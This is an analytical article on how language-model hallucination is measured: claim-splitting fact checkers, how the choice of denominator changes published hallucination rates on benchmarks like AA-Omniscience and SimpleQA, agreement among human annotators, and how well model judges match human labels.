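*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits the response into claims, rewrites each one to make sense alone, for instance by replacing "he" with a name, and then discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes a search query, reads the results and decides what to search for next. After several searches, it labels the claim supported or not supported.

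Because the share of supported claims alone would favour very short answers, Wei, Yang and colleagues use the same kind of score as the LongWiki task. It is the harmonic mean of

precision = supported claims / all relevant claims

recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

where *K* is the number of supported claims a reader is assumed to want. With K = 64, a response with 8 claims, all supported, scores 0.22. A response with 64 supported claims and 16 unsupported ones scores 0.89. The second response is much more informative, but one in five of its claims lacks support, and anyone who subtracted these scores from 1 to get a hallucination rate would rank the two the wrong way round.

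VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) was designed to address a weakness in both methods, which treat nearly every claim as verifiable. Its extraction model reads each sentence with its neighbours and extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a specific event or state. It extracts nothing from advice, opinions or hypothetical statements. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim and has a model decide whether the results support it.

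| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
| Opinion or advice | checked like any other claim | checked if relevant to the question | not extracted |
| Factual claim with no evidence either way | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |

In an invented example, a biography makes ten claims. Seven are on Wikipedia, one is false, one is true but appears only on another website, and one calls the subject "an inspiring figure". FActScore would probably find three of the ten unsupported, or 30%. SAFE would find the other website and reject two of the ten, or 20%, if it treats the opinion as relevant and finds no support for it. VeriScore would skip the opinion and reject one of nine, or 11%.

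None of the three final scores distinguishes contradicted claims from merely unsupported ones, so one minus the score is a rate of unsupported claims.

Wei, Yang and colleagues compared SAFE's labels with those human annotators had given about 16,000 claims for the FActScore study. SAFE agreed with the annotators on 72% of the claims. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and found SAFE right in 76 and the annotators right in 19. If that sample is representative, SAFE was right and the annotators wrong on about 21% of all claims, and the reverse was true for about 5%.

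The comparison is weaker evidence for SAFE than it looks, because the annotators had checked claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements could use the wider web. Some of the annotators' "errors" may therefore have been correct applications of their instructions, such as marking a true claim unsupported because Wikipedia omits it. The result also doesn't measure accuracy on the 72% of claims where SAFE and the annotators agreed, since both could have been wrong.

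### How the split changes the score

The way a method splits a text into claims can change the score even if the text and the evidence stay the same. Take the sentence "Marie Curie, a Polish-born physicist, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921", in which only the year is wrong. One method might extract two claims, that Curie was a Polish-born physicist and that she won the chemistry prize in 1921, so half of the claims would be false. A finer split could produce five claims (her birthplace, her profession, the fact that she won a Nobel Prize, its field and its year), and only 20% would be false.

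*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) tested several methods of splitting text into claims and found that FActScore depends on which one is used. A higher score did not necessarily mean a better split. A method based on an earlier dataset, WiCE, produced claims that followed from the original text and covered most of it, but it often left several facts in one claim. The examples in the prompt seemed to affect the split more than the instructions did, although using fewer examples had little effect on the split's quality or the score.

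Splitting can also introduce errors. For one method, the original text supported only 86% of the extracted claims. The other 14% were the splitter's mistakes, but an evaluator would attribute them to the model that wrote the text. If all of them failed the fact check, an accurate text would appear to have a 14% error rate. A text in which 6% of claims were false could appear to have an error rate anywhere from about 5% to 19%, depending on how many of the spurious claims were true. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* recommends discarding any extracted claim that the original text does not support.

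Comparing whole methods mixes the effect of how answers are split into claims with the effect of the evidence used to check them. *MedScore* (2025), a study of medical answers, separated these effects by applying the same verification methods to claims from FActScore, VeriScore and its own splitter. It also tested Core, an add-on that makes padding less effective by filtering claims after the split. Changing the verification method greatly altered the factuality score too. Two claim-level rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same splitter and the same evidence.

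### Wrong answers divided by what?

With short factual questions, each answer usually counts as one unit, so the main choice is the denominator. AA-Omniscience, a widely quoted benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

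A rate of 70% means that a model gave a wrong answer to 70% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and a partial answer or none to the other 30%. If the model answered 68.4% of all questions correctly, it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions (0.316 × 0.70).

Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Any two of accuracy, net score and hallucination rate are enough to calculate the third. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly. Since it fails to answer 32% correctly, its hallucination rate must be about 22/32, or 69%.

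The table applies this to four models, using figures from the same source and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its net score of 48 and its hallucination rate of 50%. The last column ignores partial answers. All the calculated figures are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, as a share of responses that were not correct | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
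|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 69% | 22% | 24% |

The words in brackets are settings for how much reasoning a model does. All three rates put these models in the same order, but the gaps between the models differ greatly from one rate to another. Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is about 17 times Gemini 4 Argon's by the official definition, 11 times as a share of all questions and 6 times as a share of the answers given. The net score ranks the models differently, with Carbon on 54, Opus on 48, and Argon and Fable both on 46. Argon makes far fewer mistakes than Fable but also gives far fewer correct answers, and the net score gives equal weight to both differences.

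The choice of denominator changed the order of some models from late 2025. In *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5 (high) and Grok 4 both had an accuracy of 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Gemini 3 Pro later reached an accuracy of 54% with a hallucination rate of 88%, the worst of the three. As a share of all questions, however, Gemini 3 Pro was wrong 40% of the time, less often than GPT-5 (49%) and slightly more often than Grok 4 (39%).

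For the same reason, the official rate can rise without an increase in wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50%, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If accuracy had risen from 62% to 68% between the two, both models would have answered about 19% of all questions wrongly.

The official rate also depends on how the judge handles abstentions. Of the questions Gemini 4 Argon didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to only about 4%, so nearly all the rest were abstentions or partial answers. If a judge mistook 2% of those for wrong answers, the hallucination rate would rise from 4% to about 6%.

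### "Hallucinates 4.2% of the time"

News reports often leave out the denominator. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) writes that Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time" on AA-Omniscience v1.1. The benchmark defines this rate as a percentage of the responses that were not correct, but most readers would take it as a percentage of all questions or answers. Voss also reports that the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers would be at most 2.3% of the total.

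The same article says that Grok 4.2 "still hallucinated on roughly 22%" of complex questions, according to a Stanford report that draws on AA-Omniscience data. If that figure is the benchmark's hallucination rate, Grok answered less than 22% of the questions wrongly. With an accuracy of 50%, for instance, it would have answered 11% wrongly. The article also lists these figures alongside Vectara's rates for summarisation, which are shares of all the summaries scored.

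Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 11% for Carbon with high reasoning, so the 4.2% probably comes from another setting and needs a label. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) calls Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate" in a headline, although Artificial Analysis had ranked it second, behind Argon. Argon had the lower rate whether wrong answers are divided by all questions or only by those not answered correctly.

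The Decoder, a news site about AI, explained the metric when it reported Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 88%. It described the rate as a share of "all incorrect attempts" and said that a high value indicates overconfidence, not ignorance. This is much closer to the actual definition than the everyday reading, that the model answers 88% of questions wrongly, but the denominator also includes questions the model did not attempt. The everyday reading is impossible for Gemini 3 Pro, because the model answered 54% of questions correctly.

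Artificial Analysis has also used the word in more than one sense. At the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) wrote that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. This compares wrong answers with correct ones across all the questions, so it means that only three models had a net score of at least zero. A model can have a hallucination rate well above 50% and still give more right answers than wrong ones, as Claude Fable 5.1 does.

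### Reporting the three outcomes separately

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, avoids much of this confusion. Wei, Karina and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). A model judge compares each response with a reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The paper reports the percentage of all questions that received each label, and the percentage of attempted questions that the model answered correctly.

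Anyone can calculate the other rates from those shares. The models below are long out of date, but they show how much the choice matters:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Incorrect / all | Incorrect / attempted | Incorrect / not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 61% | 61% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 36% | 56% | 51% |
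| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 20% | 79% | 21% |

Claude 3 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate if wrong answers are divided by all questions, or by the questions not answered correctly, as in AA-Omniscience. It has the highest if they are divided by attempted questions, as in HalluLens. It declined three quarters of the questions, but was usually wrong when it answered. GPT-4o almost never declined, so its rate is nearly the same whether wrong answers are divided by all questions or by attempted ones, and is close to 100% under AA-Omniscience's definition.

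The three rates are useful for different purposes. The share of all questions answered wrongly, 20% for Haiku, estimates how many errors a service would produce if its users asked similar questions. Someone who has just received an answer would want the share of attempted questions that were wrong, which is 79%. The AA-Omniscience rate, 21%, measures how often the model gives a wrong answer, rather than, say, declining to answer, when it does not give the right one. A user who saw only the 79% would get the opposite impression of Haiku from one who saw only the 21%.

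### Willingness to guess or lack of knowledge

The argument for leaving correct answers out of the denominator is that it separates a model's behaviour from its knowledge. Suppose one model knows the answers to 80% of the questions and another to 40%, and each answers half of the rest wrongly. They answer 10% and 30% of all questions wrongly, but both have an AA-Omniscience hallucination rate of 50%. A developer who wants to train a model to admit ignorance needs to know the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis argued when it launched the benchmark that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question.

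This denominator also makes the rate less dependent on how many easy questions a benchmark includes. In announcing version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a combined score from nine benchmarks, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had removed questions from AA-Omniscience that no longer separate the models. A model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong, and declines 200 has an AA-Omniscience rate of 50%. Removing 200 questions that it got right leaves that rate unchanged but raises its wrong answers from 20% to 25% of the total. Artificial Analysis also added and revised questions in the same update, so actual rates could still change.

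The rate is an imperfect measure of guessing, however. Artificial Analysis describes it as the tendency to guess when a model does not know the answer, but the benchmark records only whether the answer was correct. A model that learned a common misconception in training may be confidently wrong, and its error counts toward the rate even though it did not guess. Lucky guesses lower the rate because they count as correct and drop out of the denominator. If a model guesses on 200 of 400 questions it cannot answer and gets 50 of them right, its hallucination rate is 150/350, or 43%, although it guessed half the time. Partial answers count in the denominator but not in the numerator, so a model could also lower its rate by replacing wrong answers with incomplete ones.

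A more serious objection is that the rate can penalise models for answering more questions correctly. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly and the other 5% wrongly has a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that gets 10% right and 10% wrong and declines the rest has a rate of 11%, although it makes twice as many mistakes and is far less useful. The better model's rate also has a small denominator, only 150 questions in a benchmark of 3,000.

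The objection has consequences for the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Claude Fable 5.1 answers about 68% of the questions correctly and 22% wrongly, which leaves 10% declined or partly answered. Suppose a new version learned the answers to half of that last group and changed in no other way:

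| | Current version | Version that knows more |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 73% |
| Wrong | 22% | 22% |
| Declined or partly answered | 10% | 5% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 81% |
| Net score | 46 | 51 |
| Contribution to the Intelligence Index | 8.36 points | 8.23 points |

The new version would answer more questions correctly and no more wrongly, yet its hallucination rate would rise by 12 points and its contribution to the index would fall slightly. In practice, a model that learns more will probably also correct some of its wrong answers. If the new knowledge replaced wrong answers and other failures in proportion, the hallucination rate would stay at 69% and the index would rise. The rate rises only when a model mostly learns answers to questions it would previously have declined.

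## How far human annotators agree with each other

Researchers test model judges against human labels, so mistakes in the labels distort the judges' measured accuracy. Published papers often give too little information to assess the quality of the labels. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 61 papers published at major language-processing venues between 2019 and 2024. Five evaluations gave no definition of hallucination, 18 gave no annotation guidelines, and 41 mentioned no quality checks such as training or a pilot study. Twenty-seven did not report how much annotators agreed, although a chart in the survey puts that number at 20.

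The definitions also varied. Most evaluations checked the output against the text the model had received, and seven checked it against outside knowledge. The surveyors could not tell what the annotators had used for 11 evaluations. One evaluation defined a score of 0 as "no stuff that is not factual". Only six evaluations gave examples in their guidelines.

Of the 37 evaluations that reported agreement, the surveyors classed agreement as high in 20, medium in 15 and low in two. They suspect that researchers with poor agreement chose not to report it, in which case the published figures make annotators look more consistent than they are. The surveyors read the papers that used the relevant terms most often, not a random sample. They also didn't measure their own agreement when they coded the papers, though two of them rechecked every entry.

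### Why agreement varies between tasks

Annotators may disagree because one of them makes a slip, such as overlooking a wrong date or clicking the wrong label, or lacks the expertise to recognise an error. They may also disagree because the claim is ambiguous, so that even careful, well-informed people reach different answers. An agreement statistic does not distinguish between these causes.

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives some idea of how much ambiguity affects agreement, because annotators were asked to mark when they were unsure. Four freelancers, who had passed a screening test and received feedback during the work, and one of the researchers checked 560 claims from answers to questions about the news. They had nine or ten articles for each claim and could call it supported if the articles stated or strongly implied it. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 overall, 0.68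 for the 56% of claims on which no annotator was unsure, and 0.38 for the rest.

Metropolitansky and Larson compare this with AmbiFC, a fact-checking dataset that Glockner and colleagues published in 2024. In AmbiFC, alpha was 0.55 for claims that annotators were certain about and 0.21 for claims they were not certain about, even though each passage had at most 20 sentences. The screening and feedback may explain why the freelancers agreed more on a harder task.

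Doubt is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show why annotators disagreed. When Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the disputed claims, they found that some annotators had made mistakes and others had read the claim or the evidence differently but reasonably. They do not say how many cases of each they found. In addition, 13% of the claims required articles that the freelancers did not have, so some annotators lacked the evidence rather than the skill to judge them.

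Agreement between annotators can vary with the kind of text, even when the instructions stay the same. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023), three annotators marked the hallucinated passages in each text written by Llama-2-13B. Fleiss' kappa was 0.55 for restaurant descriptions based on a short list of attributes, 0.50 for conversational replies based on one sentence of facts, and 0.39 for summaries of news articles.

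Agreement was lower on the summaries than on the replies. A likely reason is that annotators had to search a whole article before they could say that a detail was missing from it. Rare hallucinations can lower kappa, but that does not explain the difference here, because annotators found hallucinations in 28% of the summaries and 70% of the replies, which are about equally far from half.

| Material | What annotators checked it against | Agreement |
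|---|---|---|
| Short Arabic answers (*HalluScore*) | a verified reference answer | kappa 0.94–0.98 |
| Claims about news, nobody unsure (*VeriTrail*) | nine or ten articles | alpha 0.68 |
| Claims about news, someone unsure (*VeriTrail*) | nine or ten articles | alpha 0.38 |
| Claims, annotators certain (AmbiFC) | up to 20 sentences | alpha 0.55 |
| Claims, annotators uncertain (AmbiFC) | up to 20 sentences | alpha 0.21 |
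| Restaurant descriptions (CH-Wang and colleagues) | a list of attributes | kappa 0.55 |
| Conversational replies (CH-Wang and colleagues) | one sentence | kappa 0.50 |
| News summaries (CH-Wang and colleagues) | a full article | kappa 0.39 |

The first row comes from the Arabic competition data that Alansari and colleagues describe. Two annotators compared brief answers with a verified answer and its supporting evidence, using a preset rule for hedged mistakes. They had little to search and few borderline cases to decide. Agreement was lower when people had to make finer distinctions. In the other half of the competition data, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the detailed type. In *FaithBench*, alpha also fell, to 0.58, when "questionable" became a separate category.

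Training reduces disagreement between annotators but does not eliminate it. CH-Wang and colleagues gave another professional annotator the labelled training examples, a practice round and feedback, then compared the annotator's labels with the majority labels. They measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of hallucinated texts the annotator caught with the share of the annotator's flags that were correct. The annotator scored 0.89 on the replies, 0.79 on the restaurant descriptions and 0.55 on the news summaries, compared with 0.79, 0.71 and 0.43 for random flagging at the best possible rate.

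### Passing a summary that is mostly right

Under the faithfulness criterion, a summary passes only if every sentence passes, but annotators may be more forgiving. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suggest that checking every sentence of a long text takes so much effort that people rely on a general impression and accept a summary when most of its sentences are faithful.

Most benchmarks publish a single label per summary, so Zhang and colleagues had five open-weight models judge each sentence separately. A sentence scored 1 if judged faithful and 0 if not. They then took the minimum and the mean of each summary's sentence scores. The minimum is the strict rule, since it is 1 only if every sentence is faithful, while the mean is the share of faithful sentences. A three-sentence summary with one error has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. Finally, they calculated how strongly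 each measure correlates with the benchmark's label for the whole summary.

If annotators follow the strict rule and the judge makes no mistakes, the minimum is identical to the human label and their correlation is 1. The correlation ρ between the mean and the human label is lower:

ρ² = M × p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1))

Here *M* is the number of sentences and *p* is the probability that each one is faithful. With three sentences and a *p* of 0.9, ρ is 0.95. So if the mean matches a benchmark's human labels at least as well as the minimum does, that would suggest the annotators were averaging.

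The judge's own mistakes can produce the same pattern. One false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean of three sentences by only a third. If the judge in the example above mislabels 10% of sentences, both correlations fall to about 0.59. With a less accurate judge, the mean would correlate better than the minimum, even though the annotators were perfectly strict.

Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how accurate a judge must be for the test to be valid. The maximum error rate is 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN, a collection of labelled news summaries, and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, which contains answers and claims from other sources. For DiverSumm, which has longer summaries, and HaluEval, any error rate below 50% is acceptable. An annotator labelled the sentences of 25 texts from each benchmark, and the judges' estimated error rates ranged from 10% to 29%, all within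 the limits.

The table shows the results. The two correlations are those of Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge overall.

| Benchmark | Judges for which the mean matched better | Correlation: minimum | Correlation: mean | Labelled faithful but flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
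| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The last two columns come from a separate check. Zhang and colleagues looked for texts that the benchmark labels faithful but in which all five judges flagged a sentence. An annotator reviewed up to 25 of these texts per benchmark and confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as unfaithful. One summary labeled faithful said Barcelona were six points clear, but the article said the manager was six games away from winning the title. Other confirmed errors included leftover website text, such as an invitation to click for more Manchester United news, which many people would not call a hallucination.

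The check shows that accepted summaries contain real errors. The evidence that annotators average over sentences is weaker, especially on the two benchmarks with the clearest results. HaluEval has no human faithfulness labels for its summaries. Its 10,000 "faithful" summaries were published with the news articles and assumed to be accurate, and ChatGPT wrote the other 10,000 with deliberate errors. In AggreFact-Other, the annotator could not label 54% of the sampled sentences, mostly because the software had cut the text into fragments. The two rules give different results only for texts that mix faithful and unfaithful sentences, and only 4% of the sampled texts did. For two of the judges, an absurd rule that accepts a text if any sentence is faithful matched the human labels better than the mean did.

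On the other two benchmarks, the differences are small and not all the judges agree. Small differences don't show that annotators were strict, because the mean's correlation was only 0.03 higher than the minimum's in a simulation of AggreFact-CNN where 60% of the labels followed the averaging rule. But many of the real labels in AggreFact-CNN could not have come from a general impression. For 368 of its 1,017 summaries, annotators marked individual errors, and the benchmark's creators then rejected every summary with a relevant error.

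The judges' accuracy is also less certain than Zhang and colleagues report. They write that the confidence intervals for the error rates all fall below the limits, which are 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. But all the intervals they list for AggreFact-CNN extend above its limit, as do three of those for AggreFact-Other. Their proof also assumes that a judge is equally likely to err in either direction, but they instructed the judges to reject a sentence when in doubt.

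A second experiment avoids one of these problems by using human labels for single sentences. Zhang and colleagues had a model split about 10,000 summary sentences from two datasets, TofuEval and MSumBench, into roughly five claims each. For every judge on both datasets, the mean of the claim scores matched the human label better than the minimum did. For Qwen3-32B on TofuEval, the correlation was 0.47 for the mean and 0.34 for the minimum. A manual check covered 20 sentences that annotators had accepted but that contained a claim all five judges had rejected. Nine of them had a real error. One said that a resolution passed unanimously, while the source said only that "the ayes have it". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in splitting the sentences or judging the claims could explain part of the pattern.

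Even a clear preference for the mean would not show whether annotators tolerate errors or overlook them. Suppose annotators apply the strict rule but miss half of the unfaithful sentences. They would accept 50% of summaries with one unfaithful sentence, 25% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three, so their labels would follow the share of unfaithful sentences much as an average does.

Either habit lowers the reported hallucination rate most when errors are scattered across summaries. In the earlier example with 6% of sentences unfaithful, about 27% of five-sentence summaries contain an error. Annotators who accepted any summary whose sentences were mostly faithful would reject only 0.2% of summaries. If 40% of the labels were assigned this way and the other 60% by rejecting any summary with an error, the reported rate would be 16%.

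### Reopening disputed labels

If annotators overlook errors, rechecking suspicious labels should find some of them. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, rechecked labels in two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600). GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each summary, gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported passage they found. Both models agreed with the original human label on 82.6% of QAGS-C and 84.8% of SummEval.

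Two of the researchers then acted as adjudicators. They reviewed all 41 disputed summaries in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. They overturned 22 of the 41 labels and 78 of the 100. The outcome depended on which model disagreed with the original label and in which direction:

| Disagreement with the original label | QAGS-C: adjudicators sided with the model(s) | SummEval: adjudicators sided with the model(s) |
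|---|---|---|
| Both models found a hallucination, label said none | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Both models found none, label said hallucinated | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
| Only Gemini disagreed | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| Only GPT disagreed | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |

On QAGS-C, the new labels raised agreement between the two models and the human label by 6.4 points, to 88.9%, and raised the hallucination rate from 51.9% to 56.2%. On SummEval, relabelling 100 summaries raised the hallucination rate from 18.4% to 20.5%. If the 142 disputed summaries that nobody reviewed changed in the same proportions, the rate would reach about 23.5%, and agreement would rise by about 7.6 points, to 92.4%.

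The main objection is that the adjudicators saw the original label and both models' reasons before they decided. A specific quotation with an explanation makes a real error much easier to confirm, but it can also lead a reader to accept a doubtful one. Across both datasets, the adjudicators accepted 72 of the 78 hallucinations that at least one model reported but the original label did not include. When a model disputed a hallucination in the original label, they agreed with the model in only 28 of 63 cases. This pattern would appear if the original annotators had missed many errors, but also if the adjudicators were easily persuaded by a stated fault. A fairer test would hide where each label came from and include false reports of hallucinations with equally plausible reasons.

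Other parts of the procedure also favoured the models. If the adjudicators could not agree after discussion, a vote among five labels settled the case, and two of those labels came from the models. The researchers reopened only the disputed cases, so agreement among the models and the human label could rise but not fall. Any error that the original annotators and both models shared stayed in the data.

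The two adjudicators initially disagreed on 12% of the QAGS-C cases and 17% of the SummEval cases, although both had the same evidence. Their only guidance was the short prompt the models had received, so each relied on their own idea of what a hallucination is. Atasoy and colleagues attribute some of the disagreements to these different definitions. The study is good evidence of ambiguity, but it does not show how many of the overturned labels were simple mistakes.

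### Medical errors that annotators missed

Expertise matters more when annotators have to judge whether a claim is true, without a source document to compare it with. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions, and AI researchers first rated each answer as a whole and then checked it section by section, where a section was usually a paragraph or a list item.

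Pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time on the 1,741 sections that contained a claim, but alpha was only 0.15. Nearly all the agreement was on sections that both thought were correct. Only six sections contained an error according to all of their annotators.

Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for errors and sent 834 sections for review. Most were sections where the annotators disagreed, or where GPT-5 had found an error and the annotators had not. Each section went to a medical expert and to a professional fact-checker, who looked up published evidence. A single first-pass annotator had caught 21% of the errors by the experts' decisions and 20% by the fact-checkers'. When first-pass annotators did report an error, the experts agreed in 87% of cases and the fact-checkers in 75%.

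An average first-pass annotator marked errors in 8–10% of the sections. The experts found errors in about 84% of the sections they reviewed, which is roughly 40% of all 1,741. Their review also changed how accurate GPT-5 appeared to be as a judge. Only 2% of the errors it reported counted as real when compared with the labels on which all first-pass annotators had agreed, but 90% did once the experts' decisions were added. A researcher who stopped after the first pass would have rejected a useful judge because it found errors that people had missed.

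Some of the missed errors were serious. The experts reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgments, before they read any comments on the section. Lack of expertise does not fully explain why the first-pass annotators missed so much, since all three groups, including the medical professionals, caught few errors. Small mistakes are hard to notice in a long answer that is mostly correct. Even the experts said in 12% of their judgments that they would need to do more research.

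Part of the gap comes from a change in criteria. Under the first-pass guidelines, annotators did not have to verify references or report missing information, but adjudicators sometimes counted a section as wrong because of a faulty reference or an omission. Adjudicators also read the comments from GPT-5 and the earlier annotators before making their final decision, so the objection to Atasoy and colleagues' study applies here too.

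The adjudicators did not agree well with each other either. Two medical experts reviewing the same section gave the same verdict in 81% of cases, with an alpha of 0.05. Alpha is low partly because nearly every section in this group contained an error. Two fact-checkers agreed in 67% of cases, and an expert and a fact-checker in 73%. Cecil and Freedman warn against treating any single adjudicator as the truth. They also say their method does not separate real disagreement from slips, such as a wrong click or a lapse from tiredness, but that further study of the data, perhaps with another round of adjudication, might.

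Annotators may have rated whole answers by general impression. Most longer answers with the highest possible average rating had at least one section with an error. When every section of a one- or two-section answer was wrong, the most common rating was still "fully accurate". The correlation between an answer's rating and its share of faulty sections was only −0.39.

Cecil and Freedman found the same problem in part of MedExpert, an earlier set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. They gave medical experts sections in which GPT-5 had found an error and the original annotators had not, and the experts confirmed an error in 78% of them. Some of the errors were trivial or outside the original study's focus on clinical harm, such as how to classify a cheese, but others could hurt someone, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test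 that takes fluid from around the fetus. The 78% can't be used to estimate how many errors the full dataset contains, because the sections were chosen for the disagreement between GPT-5 and the annotators.

### What extra annotators can fix

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is a majority vote among three annotators. This works well when each person catches most errors. If three annotators each catch 80% of errors independently, the majority vote catches 90%. But if each catches only 20%, as in the medical study, the majority vote catches just 10%, half as many as one person working alone. Counting every error that at least one of the three reports would catch 49%, but it would also produce more false positives, which someone then has to review. Cecil and Freedman recommend having several annotators and a model collect possible errors first, then having adjudicators decide which are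 real.

A majority vote cannot make up for missing expertise, because annotators who don't know the same fact, such as the "Red Devils" nickname in the football story, will make the same mistake. Such cases need an annotator who knows the subject or has time to look it up.

For ambiguous claims, adding annotators mainly gives a better estimate of how opinions are split. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest publishing that split alongside the single label. Cecil and Freedman did something similar when they compared ratings with errors, counting an error that one of three adjudicators found in a section as a third of an error.

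## How far model judges agree with human annotators

Researchers usually validate a model judge against human labels, and reported agreement ranges from little better than guessing to complete. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested the same judges on four sets of human-labelled summaries, which shows how much agreement depends on the material. Most of the team worked at Vectara, and the judges they tested included Vectara's detector, HHEM.

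AggreFact contains summaries by older, smaller systems. The RAGTruth summaries come from models such as GPT-4 and Llama-2, and the TofuEval summaries are of meetings. FaithBench contains hard cases on which several detectors had disagreed. Tamber and colleagues used only the FaithBench summaries that people had labelled unwanted or consistent, and left out those labelled benign or questionable.

The language models received three prompts. One requires step-by-step reasoning about the whole summary, and another comes from FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark. The third, from a tool called RAGAS, lists claims to verify. The table shows balanced accuracy for two trained detectors and two prompted models.

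| Judge | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | *FaithBench* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1, whole summary | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| HHEM-2.1, claim by claim | 73.2% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, whole summary | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, claim by claim | 74.3% | 73.3% | 76.9% | 60.1% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |
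| GPT-4o, FACTS prompt | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o, claim by claim | 75.9% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 65.3% | 73.0% |
| o3-mini, step-by-step prompt | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| o3-mini, FACTS prompt | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| o3-mini, claim by claim | 77.3% | 74.6% | 69.2% | 67.4% | 72.1% |

GPT-4o has the best average balanced accuracy in the study, at 77.4%, and the best result on *FaithBench* is 68.8%. With a judge at 77.4%, the measured difference between two models' hallucination rates is about 55% of the true difference. At 68.8%, it is about 38%.

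On whole *FaithBench* summaries, HHEM scores 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is partly because the articles were selected using disagreements among detectors that included HHEM, so the sample probably contains an unusual number of HHEM's mistakes. GPT-4o with the step-by-step prompt had the same disadvantage. But o3-mini was not used in the selection, and its best score was still almost 14 points lower on *FaithBench* than on AggreFact.

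No prompt was best in every case. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 68.8% on TofuEval with the FACTS prompt and 83.4% with the step-by-step prompt. On *FaithBench*, GPT-4o and o3-mini both did worst with the step-by-step prompt, even though it gave them their best average scores.

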